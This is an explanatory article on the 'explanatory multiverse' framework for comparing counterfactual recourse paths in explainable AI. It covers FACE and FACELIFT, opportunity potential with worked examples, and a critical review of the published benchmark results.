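# The explanatory multiverse: Kacper Sokol and colleagues on comparing counterfactual paths

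## What problem does the explanatory multiverse address?

The explanatory multiverse is a framework for comparing the ways a person could turn an unwanted automated decision into a wanted one. Kacper Sokol, Edward Small and Yueqing Xuan developed it and presented their first paper on it at a machine learning workshop in 2023. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2025), published in the journal *Machine Learning*, gives the full account. The framework belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, which develops methods for showing people why a model produced an output and what would have produced a different one.

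A refused loan is the usual example. A bank records each applicant's income, debts, length of employment and number of credit cards, and each of these is a feature. A classifier is a model that uses the features to assign the applicant to a class, here "approve" or "refuse". If each feature is one axis of a space, every applicant is a point in that space, and the classifier divides the space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals. The decision boundary is the border between the two regions.

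The refused applicant's record, with these features unchanged, is the factual instance. A counterfactual instance is a changed version of that record that the classifier would approve. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have offered the loan if that income had been £45,000. The bank can give this explanation without disclosing how the model works. Algorithmic recourse refers to the actions a person can take to reverse the decision, such as getting a promotion, working extra hours or changing employer to raise their income to £45,000.

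### From the nearest change to a feasible path

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. Their method searches for a point that receives the desired score and is as close as possible to the factual instance, an idea based on the "closest possible world" in the philosophical literature on counterfactuals. Pounds of income and years of employment can't be compared directly, so they suggested measuring each change relative to that feature's normal spread in the data, then adding up the results. This favours explanations that alter only a few features. They also wrote that a range of diverse counterfactuals may often help more than the closest one, since much depends on which features a person can change.

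Nothing in this search prevents it from returning a change that nobody can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, therefore restricted the search to changes open to the person concerned. They worked with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the results and approve if the total reaches a threshold. With x for the applicant's features, a for a set of changes to them and f for the classifier, the task is to

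minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

+1 stands for approval, and A(x) contains only the changes feasible for this applicant. An immutable feature such as age cannot change. Some other features can change in only one direction; for example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If no permitted change leads to approval, the calculation proves that this applicant has no recourse under this model. If several do, the software can list them. Ustun and colleagues describe a hypothetical applicant who could get approved by going from five credit cards to three, reducing a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

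Each item on such a list is still a single jump from x to x + a, but people can rarely make the change in one step. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant may as well wait. But an applicant who needs credit at once and can move straight to a better-paid job should focus on income. The distance between two points on a chart doesn't account for time, so it can't show which advice is better.

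Changing one feature can also change others. Barocas and colleagues note that a new job raises income but resets the length of employment, so the applicant may reach the recommended income and still be refused. Waiting for a raise in the current job improves both features, so a smaller increase in income than the explanation recommended may be enough.

The order of the steps also matters. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) mention low-skilled mortgage applicants told to double their salary, which may be hard to do without first acquiring skills. Some steps are also hard to reverse. An applicant who resigns to retrain cannot count on getting the old job back if the course goes badly. A nearest counterfactual instance can therefore correctly show what would change the classifier's decision and still be a poor plan to follow.

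Poyiadzi and colleagues responded to this problem with FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), which they presented at a conference in February 2020. The method looks for a counterfactual path rather than a single point. The path is the sequence of steps from the factual instance to a counterfactual one, and every step is a record that already exists in the data. The reasoning is that if earlier applicants occupy every position along the path, each close to the next, then the change has some precedent.

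To find such a path, FACE links each record to others nearby and gives every link a cost. In one version of the method, with the weighting that Poyiadzi and colleagues used in their experiments, the cost of the link between records i and j is

w(i, j) = −log p(m) × d(i, j),

where d is the distance between the two records, m is the point halfway between them and p is the estimated density of the data at that point. A link across a thinly populated region therefore costs more than an equally long link through a crowded one. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the cheapest chain of links to a record which the classifier approves with enough confidence and which itself lies in a dense enough region. The applicant can impose conditions too. Someone who is unwilling to divorce, for instance, can have all the links that involve a divorce taken out.

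Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate the result with four candidate counterfactuals around one refused case. The nearest lies in an almost empty region. Another is further inside the approval region but just as isolated. The other two have plenty of data around them, and they prefer the more distant one because a continuous band of data leads to it, while the closer one lies across a gap. They avoid empty regions because classifiers tend to be less reliable there, and an applicant who obtains a loan by moving to such a position may be unable to repay it.

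It is unclear how far precedent in the data supports feasibility. The records along a FACE path normally belong to different people, so they show that somebody has been in each position, but not that anybody has moved from one to the next. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, describes the link between such a chain and actionability as a hypothesis. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial data set and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a series of other zeros. They did not compare its paths with changes that actually occurred, leaving that to future work.

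Researchers are still working on feasibility. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the idea of replacing one large change with several simpler steps, but each step need only be a likely record, not an existing one. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) report that current methods still often fail to produce feasible advice, and give the example of a recommendation to change one's race to get a job offer.

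### Several paths, but no comparison between them

By the time of the 2023 workshop, explainers (the programs that generate these explanations) could return several counterfactuals for one person, and some could supply a path to each, but they did little with the collection. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Chris Russell that produces a varied list by ruling out changes it has already proposed, then ranks the list by distance from the factual instance. The ranking shows the applicant which option requires the smallest change, but not how the options relate to one another.

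Sokol and colleagues point out that existing methods make sure the steps and destination of each path meet the chosen constraints, but treat each path as independent of the others. An applicant who receives three paths cannot see whether they begin with the same step, how long they overlap, or whether starting on one makes the others harder to complete. The applicant therefore doesn't know which first step keeps the other paths available. Sokol and colleagues use the term "explanatory multiverse" for all the possible counterfactual paths from one factual instance, together with their spatial relations.

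The omission matters mainly because people often do not complete the path they chose. Recourse can take a long time, and Sokol and colleagues point out that a person may fail or give up along the way because circumstances change. They add that the steps already taken may then make it difficult or even impossible to adapt. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) refers to other work on this problem, under the name "iterative partial fulfilment", in which a person carries out only part of the suggested action and then needs new recourse from their new position.

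Sokol and colleagues explain the idea with a two-dimensional figure in which several lettered paths lead from one factual instance towards the region of desired decisions. Path A is short, but it crosses a region without data, so there is no precedent for the positions along it. Path B ends near the decision boundary, where a small correction to the applicant's record or a minor update of the model could turn the approval back into a refusal. Paths D and F avoid both problems, but their destinations are far away. E marks segments that several paths share, from which a person can still reach more than one destination.

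A search for the nearest counterfactual would favour A. A method like FACE would avoid A because of the missing data, and a strict confidence threshold would exclude B. It would then choose among the remaining paths by their length and the density of data along them. Neither method would favour a path for sharing segments with others, although those segments may be the most useful part of the figure for someone who is unsure of reaching a particular destination.

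A longer route can be worth taking if it shares its first steps with another route, as an invented example shows. Suppose one path to approval takes five units of effort and shares no steps with any other. A second route starts with a professional certificate, which takes three units and qualifies the applicant for either of two better-paid jobs. Getting either job takes another three units, for a total of six. If everything goes to plan, the direct path takes one unit less effort. But suppose the applicant's chosen option becomes unavailable after three units, perhaps because an employer stops hiring. On the direct path, the applicant has to start again by the other route, which brings the total to nine. An applicant who has already earned the certificate can pursue the other job and still needs only six units in total.

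If p is the probability of such a setback, the direct path takes 5(1 − p) + 9p, or 5 + 4p, units on average, while the shared route takes 6. The shared route is therefore better when p is greater than one in four. Below that level, the applicant spends extra units on flexibility that is unlikely to be needed. The example assumes that the second job stays open and that the three wasted units do no further damage. If the abandoned steps were hard to reverse, the shared route would be better at an even lower risk.

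### How the work developed

Small, then a doctoral student at RMIT University in Melbourne, presented the idea in a seminar at the University of Bristol in June 2023. In the seminar abstract, *The Explanatory Multiverse*, Small (2023) described what makes an explanation good and complete as an open problem, and asked what information a user should see. Dela Cruz (2023) quoted Small's reasons for the work in a news item, also titled *The Explanatory Multiverse*, published on 29 June. Small said that people greatly value choice when making decisions, and are also likely to over-commit to a decision once they have made it, which is the sunk cost fallacy. The aim was to find paths "that allow a user to easily change their mind" and lose little by doing so. Small thought this especially important when people lack some of the relevant information at the start, and named healthcare as an area for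 later application.

*Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, the first paper, by Small, Xuan and Sokol, appeared in 2023 at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop on counterfactuals in minds and machines. It set out three criteria for comparing paths (agency, loss of opportunity and choice complexity) and tried them on two toy examples, one with artificial two-dimensional data and one with handwritten digits. A revision in May 2024 added opportunity potential, a single measure meant to cover all three criteria, and tests on two data sets. The 2025 journal article extended the tests to six data sets, three of tabular records and three of images, using graph-based software called FACELIFT.

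All three authors helped conceive the work, and Sokol was the lead investigator. Sokol developed the concept of the explanatory multiverse. Small developed the version that uses vectors, in which a path is a series of movements through a continuous space. Xuan developed the version that uses graphs, in which a path follows links between existing records, as in FACE.

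## How are counterfactual paths measured and compared?

The explanatory multiverse uses paths generated by an existing explainer such as FACE. Small and colleagues compare these paths on agency, loss of opportunity and choice complexity.

### Three criteria

Agency is the number of choices a person still has, as they move along a path, that lead to diverse counterfactuals. Small and colleagues propose measuring it by counting the paths the person can still take from a given step to representative counterfactuals. The counterfactuals have to be diverse because ten approvals that differ by a few pounds of income are not really ten different choices.

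Loss of opportunity is the drop in the share of counterfactuals that a person can still reach without backtracking after taking a step. Backtracking may be difficult or impossible. In Sokol and colleagues' example, a loan applicant can qualify in several ways, but getting a full-time job is incompatible with pursuing higher education. Taking the job moves the applicant closer to some approvals but rules out the paths that involve getting a degree.

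Choice complexity is the loss of opportunity that accumulates along a path. It is lower when paths split later, because the person can make more progress before committing to one set of outcomes. Small and colleagues suggest measuring it by the distance, or the number and size of steps, from the factual instance to the first divergence that has consequences for the person. A longer distance means lower choice complexity.

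Suppose the applicant has four paths to approval, two through full-time jobs and two through degree courses, and all four also require clearing an overdue debt and opening a savings account. If the applicant clears the debt and opens the account first, all four paths are still open after two steps. Accepting full-time work then reduces them to two, and choosing an employer leaves one. If the applicant commits to full-time work first, only two paths remain after one step, and clearing the debt afterwards does not reopen the other two.

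Both plans start with all four counterfactuals and end with one, so adding up the losses gives three quarters in each case and would not distinguish them. The distance to the first divergence captures when the losses happen, and it is two steps in the first plan and zero in the second.

The criteria can also conflict. Small and colleagues mention a patient who prefers a route to a diagnosis with fewer tests. Such a route branches early, which spares the patient some tests but rules out many alternatives at the start and so reduces agency. In other cases, a person may accept a small early loss of options to postpone a larger one. For example, giving up one option out of ten might lead to a long stretch that the other nine share, while keeping all ten might mean choosing between them after the second step. The first plan has lower choice complexity, but the second has more agency, at least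 at first.

Sokol and colleagues propose weighting the criteria when they conflict. They expect priorities to vary by field and do not supply weights. The three criteria also leave out some considerations, such as a patient's preference for a non-invasive examination.

### Where two paths separate

In the vector version of the framework, each step of a path is a vector listing the change in every feature. Two paths rarely have the same length or number of steps, so comparing the third step of one with the third step of the other would tell the applicant little. Small and colleagues therefore divide every path into the same number of parts, o, each an equal fraction of that path's own length. The length of a path Z with steps z₁ to zₙ is

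c_L(Z) = ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … + ‖zₙ‖,

where ‖z‖ is the length of a step. For each j from 1 to o, the procedure follows the path until it has covered j/o of the total, then records the position relative to the factual instance. (The printed formula for this subtracts one step too many, but the algorithm beside it is correct.)

Take two paths that start at the origin. Path a has the steps (3, 0) and (0, 1), and path b has the steps (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both are four units long, so dividing each into four equal parts gives a position after every unit.

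| Share of length covered | Position on a | Position on b | Distance from a's position to the nearest position on b | Distance between positions in the same row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | 1.41 |

The procedure finds the divergence point by measuring the distance from each position on path a, in order, to the nearest recorded position on path b. The paths diverge at the first position where this distance exceeds a chosen threshold, ε. If that is position o*, the share of path a before the split is (o* − 1)/o. With ε = 0.5, the example paths diverge at the third position, so half of path a is shared. With ε = 1, they never diverge, because the distance reaches 1 but does not exceed it.

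Small and colleagues warn that ε and o need careful selection, which may require knowledge of the field. In the example, dividing the paths into eight parts instead of four, with ε still at 0.5, moves the split from 50% to 62.5% of the way along path a. Dividing them into two parts makes them diverge even with ε = 1. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. With four parts and ε = 1, path a never leaves path b, but path b leaves path a at b's last position, (2, 2), which is 1.41 units from the nearest recorded position on a.

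Paths of very different lengths cause a more serious difficulty. If one path is four units long and another is forty units long along the same straight line, dividing each into four parts gives positions at 1, 2, 3 and 4 units on the first and at 10, 20, 30 and 40 on the second. The first position on the short path is nine units from the nearest recorded position on the long one, so with a small threshold the paths appear to diverge immediately, although the short path lies entirely on the long one. A larger o would correct this.

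Too few parts can also change the paths. With two parts, path a goes straight from (2, 0) to (3, 1) and misses the corner at (3, 0). Small and colleagues show a similar shortcut across a decision boundary. The original path may have avoided the area this shortcut crosses because nobody in the data had been there, so they recommend checking whether the simplified path is feasible and adjusting o if necessary.

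The divergence point shows when two paths separate but not how far apart they go. For that, Small and colleagues use the direction difference, which compares positions at the same share of each path's length:

d_E(a, b) = w₁‖a₁ − b₁‖ + w₂‖a₂ − b₂‖ + … + wₒ‖aₒ − bₒ‖.

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the positions in row j of the table and wⱼ is a weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and no weight can be larger than the one before it, so an early separation adds at least as much to the difference as an equally large late one. With four equal weights of 0.5, the direction difference between a and b is 1.41. Weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1 reduce it to 0.77, because these two paths stay together for the first half.

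Path c reaches the same destination as b but makes the changes in the opposite order, (0, 2) and then (2, 0). Its direction difference from b is 2.83 with equal weights and 3.10 with the declining weights. By this measure, b is closer to a, which ends somewhere else, than to c. That is reasonable for someone who may have to switch paths partway, because a and b require the same first two units of effort, while b and c do not meet again until the end.

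Small and colleagues also suggest using the direction difference to group similar paths. An applicant could then see a few general directions before looking at individual paths, and would have fewer options to consider at once. The user or designer again decides how similar two paths must be to belong to one group. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Sokol co-wrote, proposes also using the model's uncertainty. This is high where the classes overlap, so it may help to identify the steps at which paths are likely to branch, but the paper leaves that idea for future work.

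### How much one path contributes to another

Opportunity potential is the fraction of a path to one counterfactual that also brings the person closer to another. Small and colleagues call the path to the first counterfactual the reference path and the path to the second the comparison path. In the vector version, they treat each path as a straight line from the factual instance to its counterfactual.

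Let z_a be the vector from the factual instance to counterfactual a, and z_b the vector to counterfactual b. A person who has completed a fraction l of the reference path is at l·z_a. The squared distance that remains to b is

‖l·z_a − z_b‖² = l²(z_a · z_a) − 2l(z_a · z_b) + z_b · z_b,

where the dot product z_a · z_b multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results. This distance falls until the person reaches the point on the line nearest to b, then rises again. Setting the derivative with respect to l to zero gives that point:

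l = (z_a · z_b) / (z_a · z_a).

In the article's main text, this fraction has a minus sign in front, but in the appendix the second vector runs from b back to the factual instance, so the two signs cancel. If l is negative, the reference path leads away from b from the start, and the score is 0. If l is greater than 1, the whole reference path brings the person closer to b, and the score is 1.

Suppose an applicant at the origin could be approved at (4, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 4). The first and last require a large change in one feature, while (3, 3) requires a moderate change in both. For the path to (3, 3), the potential towards (4, 0) is (3 × 4 + 3 × 0)/(3 × 3 + 3 × 3), or 12/18. The other scores are calculated in the same way.

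| Path followed | Length | Potential towards (4, 0) | Potential towards (3, 3) | Potential towards (0, 4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (4, 0) | 4.00 | – | 0.750 | 0 | 0.375 |
| to (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.667 | – | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| to (0, 4) | 4.00 | 0 | 0.750 | – | 0.375 |

A search for the nearest counterfactual would choose (4, 0) or (0, 4). The diagonal path to (3, 3) is 6% longer, but two thirds of it brings the applicant closer to both alternatives, so it has the highest mean potential. When Small and colleagues average the scores in their own example, they include each path's potential towards itself, which is always 1. This raises every mean without changing the order.

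The scores also depend on which path the applicant is following. The path to (4, 0) has a potential of 0.75 towards (3, 3), but the potential in the other direction is 0.667.

The calculation uses only the destinations, so it cannot distinguish between two routes to the same counterfactual. Paths b and c from the earlier example both end at (2, 2) and would receive identical scores, even if one began with a full-time job and the other with a degree. Small and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the direction difference for such cases. When the best path has several steps instead of a straight line, they refer users to the graph version of opportunity potential.

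### Can one number cover all three criteria?

Small and colleagues cite their experiments as evidence that opportunity potential covers all three criteria. They report opportunity potential alongside distance but do not score each criterion separately, so the experiments cannot show how closely opportunity potential tracks the criteria.

The claim has some basis in geometry. Suppose two counterfactuals are equally far from the factual instance and the angle between their directions is θ, with θ below 90 degrees. The opportunity potential is then cos θ, and the straight paths to them become more than ε apart after a distance of about ε/sin θ. A smaller angle therefore gives both a higher score and the later divergence that low choice complexity requires.

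This agreement can fail when the distances differ. Take z_a = (1, 0) and z_b = (1, 5). The opportunity potential is 1, the highest possible score, because every part of the short reference path brings the person closer to b. But b is 5.10 units away at the start and 5 units away at the end, so completing path a removes only about 2% of the distance. Opportunity potential measures how much of the reference path is useful, not how much of the alternative it completes, which gives short reference paths an advantage. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that b will be easy to reach.

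The mean also does not reflect how many alternatives a path keeps open. A path with a potential of 0.6 towards one alternative has the same mean as a path with 0.6 towards each of ten, though the second offers far more agency. Near-duplicates can also distort the mean, so its usefulness depends on which alternatives are included. If the applicant in the earlier example had three more counterfactuals almost identical to (4, 0), the mean for the path to (4, 0) would rise from 0.375 to about 0.75 and exceed the mean for the diagonal path, even though the applicant would have gained no meaningful new choice.

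Every measure in the vector version also depends on how the features are scaled. If the first feature is income in thousands of pounds and the second is length of employment in quarters of a year, the path to (2, 1) has a potential of 0.4 towards (1, 0), and the path to (1, 2) has a potential of 0.2. Measuring employment in years changes the two destinations to (2, 0.25) and (1, 0.5). The scores become 0.49 and 0.8, which reverses their order even though the applicant's situation is the same.

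Even on a common scale, a large change may be easy for a person and a small one very hard, as Barocas and colleagues point out. Asking people how hard the changes would be helps only in part, because they may be unable to state all the constraints they face. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes realistic distance functions as an open challenge, and warns that using the same flawed distance both to generate explanations and to evaluate them can give highly misleading results. A high opportunity potential score is therefore informative only if distance in the feature space roughly matches how hard the changes are to make.

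Irreversible changes are the hardest case for the claim, because loss of opportunity is defined by what a person can reach without backtracking. If the targets are again (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4), but both features can only increase, any step along the diagonal puts (4, 0) and (0, 4) out of reach. The share of reachable counterfactuals falls at once from three out of three to one out of three. On the path to (4, 0), the applicant loses (0, 4) immediately but can still turn towards (3, 3) for the first three units. The path to (4, 0) therefore scores better on loss of opportunity, while the diagonal scores better on opportunity potential, by 0.667 to 0.375.

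The reversal is less severe if the model would also approve (4, 1), because an applicant who had reached (1, 1) could still move to (4, 1). The vector formula gives the same scores in either case. Restrictions of this kind are easier to represent in a graph, where a link can run in only one direction.

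## How does the software choose a path, and what did its tests show?

FACELIFT applies the graph version of the explanatory multiverse. It builds on FACE, which returns the shortest path to an acceptable counterfactual. FACELIFT instead collects several short paths through existing records and returns the one that helps most in reaching the other counterfactuals.

### From a data set to a single path

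The program first measures the distance between every pair of records and links each record to its k nearest neighbours. Small and colleagues used k = 20 in their tests. The links have a direction, so one record can link to another without a link back. This happens when a record in a sparse area has a record in a crowded area among its 20 nearest neighbours, but the record in the crowded area has 20 others closer to it.

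Each link is weighted by the distance between its two records. FACE also adjusts this weight for density, and in the version that FACELIFT extends, Poyiadzi and colleagues estimate density from the number of records, the distance between neighbours and k. FACELIFT's published algorithm drops the adjustment and relies on the limit of k neighbours to keep paths out of empty regions. If every record were linked to every other, each path would be a single jump, because a straight line is the shortest way between two points. A small k forces paths through intermediate records, but if k is too small, some people may have no path.

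Next, the program selects every record that the classifier assigns to the wanted class with at least a chosen probability. It finds the shortest path to each with Dijkstra's algorithm, as FACE does, and keeps the c closest counterfactuals. It then calculates the opportunity potential of each of these c paths towards the alternatives and returns the path with the highest score. With c = 1, it would return the closest counterfactual.

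The vector formula for opportunity potential assumes straight paths, so the graph version uses a different procedure. The program follows the reference path one record at a time. At each record it finds the shortest remaining distance to the alternative, and it stops when that distance no longer falls. The score is the length covered before that point divided by the full length of the reference path.

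An example graph has five links: start→p (length 2), p→q (2), q→A (1), q→B (3) and start→C (1). A, B and C are counterfactuals. The path to A, through p and q, is five units long. The distance to B is 7 at the start, 5 at p and 3 at q, but no link leads out of A. The first four of the five units bring the person closer to B, so the path's score towards B is 4/5. C can't be reached after the first step towards A, so the score towards C is 0.

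| Path followed | Length | Potential towards A | Potential towards B | Potential towards C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to A | 5 | – | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| to B | 7 | 0.57 | – | 0 | 0.29 |
| to C | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

A search by distance would choose C. FACELIFT with c = 3 would choose A, which is five times as far away.

Stopping at the first increase can give too low a score to paths that separate and later converge, because the distance to an alternative in a graph can rise and then fall again. Suppose the links, with lengths in parentheses, are start→u (1), u→v (2), v→D (1), v→E (2) and start→E (3). On the way to D, the distance to E goes from 3 at the start to 4 at u and then 2 at v. The person is closer to E after three of the four units than at the start, but the procedure stops at u and gives a score of 0.

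Small and colleagues illustrate the choice of c with a handwritten 1 that the program has to turn into a 9. The shortest path has an opportunity potential of only 0.14 because it moves away from the alternatives after its second step. The second, third and fourth shortest paths score 0.58, 0.62 and 0.35. Considering a second candidate therefore improves the best score a lot and a third improves it slightly, but a fourth doesn't help, since that path is longer than the third and scores lower.

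### The branching factor and its settings

Before introducing opportunity potential, Small and colleagues compared paths in the graph by their branching factor, which is meant to measure how easily a person could switch to another destination. They define a record's branching factor as the average shortest distance from that record to the counterfactuals it can reach, so a high value means that switching is hard. In the digit example, however, they use the negative logarithm of the average distance to the other digits, so a high value means that switching is easy.

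The two conventions have caused confusion. In the workshop paper, a path with a smaller branching factor is harder to leave. The project's documentation, reproduced on the software index page Ecosyste.ms' *facelift*, describes the same two paths but calls the one with the smaller factor easier to leave. Both versions measure distance, although agency is defined by the number of available choices, so a record with one alternative nearby can score better than one with ten alternatives slightly farther away.

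The branching factor of a whole path averages the values of its records:

r = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵖ⁻²rₚ₋₁) / (p − 2),

where p is the number of records on the path and γ is a discount factor. The accompanying text excludes the first record, since all paths share it, but the printed sum includes it. Starting the sum at r₂ would match the text and the divisor.

The description of γ also conflicts with the formula. According to the text, a γ above 1 rewards early branching, but with γ = 2, each record counts twice as much as the one before. Suppose two paths each have two intermediate records, with values of 4 then 1 on the first path and 1 then 4 on the second. Before any common factor, the first path gets 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 and the second gets 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. A γ above 1 therefore favours paths that keep alternatives close until late, which is what low choice complexity requires. Someone who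 followed the text and chose a γ below 1 to discourage early branching would get the opposite result.

The penalty λ makes undesirable changes more expensive without forbidding them. Small and colleagues first required digits to change only by gaining ink, but this left no paths at all, so they allowed the program to remove ink at λ times the cost. They set λ to 1.1. The distance from record a to record b is

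d(a, b) = √[Σ (φᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ))²],

where φᵢ is −λ if aᵢ − bᵢ is negative and 1 otherwise. The difference is negative when the feature increases from a to b, so the formula penalises increases. Ink has a high value in these images and the background is zero, which means that adding a full pixel of ink costs 1.1 and removing one costs 1. That is the reverse of the intended rule. The minus sign in front of λ has no effect, because the formula squares the result.

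The documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists a penalty of 1.1 but not the direction in which it applies, so the error may be only in the printed formula. A user who wants a strong penalty, for example on reducing an applicant's length of employment, should first test the program on a single change. The errors do not affect the published results for tabular data, where λ was 1 and the program ranked paths by opportunity potential instead of the branching factor.

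### Six data sets and three other methods

Small and colleagues compared FACELIFT with three existing methods: FACE, GrowingSphere and Prototype. FACE also used k = 20. GrowingSphere searches an expanding region around the factual instance until it finds a counterfactual. Prototype looks for counterfactuals close to typical members of the wanted class.

Three of the data sets contain records of people. German Credit has 20 features and labels applicants as good or bad credit risks. Adult Income has 14 features and separates high from low incomes. Credit Default has 23 features and concerns missed payments. Small and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each set. They generated explanations for all 257 people in German Credit the network rated as bad risks, including people from the training data because the set is small. For the other two sets, they used only people from the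 remaining 20% who received the unwanted prediction.

The other three sets contain images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or medical images (PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST). Sokol and colleagues took 1,000 images of each digit from MNIST and explained 100 images of the digit 1, with 9 as the target. The alternatives were other nines in one version of this test and different digits in another.

For each case, Small and colleagues recorded the distance from the factual instance to the chosen counterfactual and the average opportunity potential of its path towards five alternatives. Each cell below gives the two values in that order.

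| Data set | FACE | GrowingSphere | Prototype | FACELIFT, c = 5 | FACELIFT, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.16 / 0.31 | 1.68 / 0.36 | 1.14 / 0.32 | 2.40 / 0.61 | 2.54 / 0.65 |
| Adult Income | 3.59 / 0.30 | 2.64 / 0.38 | 2.84 / 0.27 | 3.71 / 0.82 | 3.90 / 0.88 |
| Credit Default | 1.10 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 1.28 / 0.73 | 1.34 / 0.79 |
| MNIST, alternatives are other digits | 79.33 / 0.23 | 71.66 / 0.25 | 91.95 / 0.20 | 103.95 / 0.35 | 110.38 / 0.36 |
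| MNIST, alternatives are nines | 79.33 / 0.38 | 71.66 / 0.48 | 91.95 / 0.53 | 105.97 / 0.59 | 114.93 / 0.63 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 23.15 / 0.14 | 21.38 / 0.17 | 24.60 / 0.21 | 29.75 / 0.51 | 31.00 / 0.58 |
| BreastMNIST | 28.58 / 0.31 | 26.36 / 0.27 | 25.34 / 0.15 | 33.54 / 0.57 | 35.03 / 0.64 |

FACELIFT has the highest opportunity potential in every row of the results table, but also the greatest distance. On German Credit with c = 5, about 61% of its path also brings the person closer to the average alternative, compared with 36% for the best baseline. Small and colleagues report that FACELIFT's lead over the best baseline is statistically significant on all three tabular datasets (p < 0.001).

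FACELIFT's lead is much smaller on the digits. Where the alternatives are other nines, FACELIFT with c = 5 scores 0.59 and Prototype scores 0.53, but Prototype's scores vary widely, with a published spread of 0.31. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 100 images, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With c = 10, it is about 3.1 standard errors.

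Small and colleagues also examined c in an ablation study, which varies one part of a method to measure how much it contributes. Raising c from 5 to 10 increases opportunity potential by 0.01 to 0.07 and distance by 4% to 8%. Most of the difference between FACE and FACELIFT already appears at c = 5. Some increase is expected because, for a fixed set of alternatives, the best score among ten candidates cannot be lower than the best among the first five.

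### What the comparison can support

FACELIFT chooses its path by opportunity potential, and Small and colleagues then judge it by the same score. Each baseline is judged on its closest counterfactual, which it selected without regard to that score. FACELIFT would therefore likely win even if the paths in its graph were no better than those available to the other methods. Giving every method the same number of candidates and the same selection rule would show how much the graph contributes.

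Sokol and colleagues describe the extra distance as small, which is reasonable in comparison with FACE. With c = 5, FACELIFT's counterfactuals are 3% to 16% farther away than FACE's on the tabular sets and 17% to 34% farther on the images. But compared with the closest baseline, the distance roughly doubles on German Credit and Credit Default and rises by 32% to 48% elsewhere.

Part of this gap comes from how the data represent categories. Each category, such as a type of housing, has its own feature with a value of 0 or 1, so moving from one category to another changes two features by 1, which adds a distance of about 1.41. Prototype's average distance of 1.14 on German Credit is less than one full change of category. FACE and FACELIFT can return only real records, which never place anyone halfway between renting and owning a home, and this accounts for some of their extra distance.

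The distance figures also don't fully measure effort, because Small and colleagues define them as the straight-line distance between the factual and counterfactual instances, which leaves out any detour along the path. The MNIST figures can't be straight-line distances on the stated scale. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so no two images can be more than 28 units apart, yet every reported distance is above 70. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the units are unclear.

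The choice of alternatives could matter more. For the tabular tests, the 2025 article describes the baselines' alternatives as at least one unit apart, to keep them diverse, while FACELIFT's are "simply counterfactuals that are ranked lower", with no minimum spacing. The May 2024 revision applies the spacing to all methods, and the 2025 article also describes it in general terms for the digit tests. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms does not mention spacing, so it is unclear which rule produced the tabular results.

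If the spacing requirement applied only to the baselines, FACELIFT had a considerable advantage, because near-duplicate alternatives can raise the mean score. The effect could be especially large on Credit Default, where GrowingSphere's chosen counterfactual is on average only 0.58 units from the start. Alternatives a full unit apart are likely to lie in quite different directions, so one path can hardly lead towards all of them.

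GrowingSphere and Prototype had a further disadvantage: they return only a destination. Small and colleagues built paths for them afterwards by repeatedly dividing the space between the start and the destination and choosing existing records from the parts. On MNIST these paths averaged slightly more than five steps, compared with 3.4 for FACE. Small and colleagues conclude that the procedure performs as well as an established method, but a similar number of steps does not show that the paths are equally good.

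The printed procedure has a problem with short distances. At each division it reduces the search radius by one unit instead of halving it. A record then has to lie within the new radius of both ends of a segment half as long as the original. No record can meet this condition if the counterfactual is less than 1.33 units away, so the procedure picks a random record from the whole data set as the intermediate step. The average distance is below 1.33 for both methods on Credit Default and for Prototype on German Credit. If the code works as printed, many of those paths include an unnecessary detour.

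Poor constructed paths cannot explain the whole result, however, because FACE needs none and still scores about the same as the other two baselines or lower on the tabular sets. FACE is also the closest match for FACELIFT, as both use 20 neighbours and move through existing records. Opportunity potential rises from 0.31 with FACE to 0.61 with FACELIFT on German Credit, from 0.30 to 0.82 on Adult Income and from 0.21 to 0.73 on Credit Default. The selection rule accounts for some of this increase and the spacing of alternatives may account for more, so these numbers do not give the size of the benefit.

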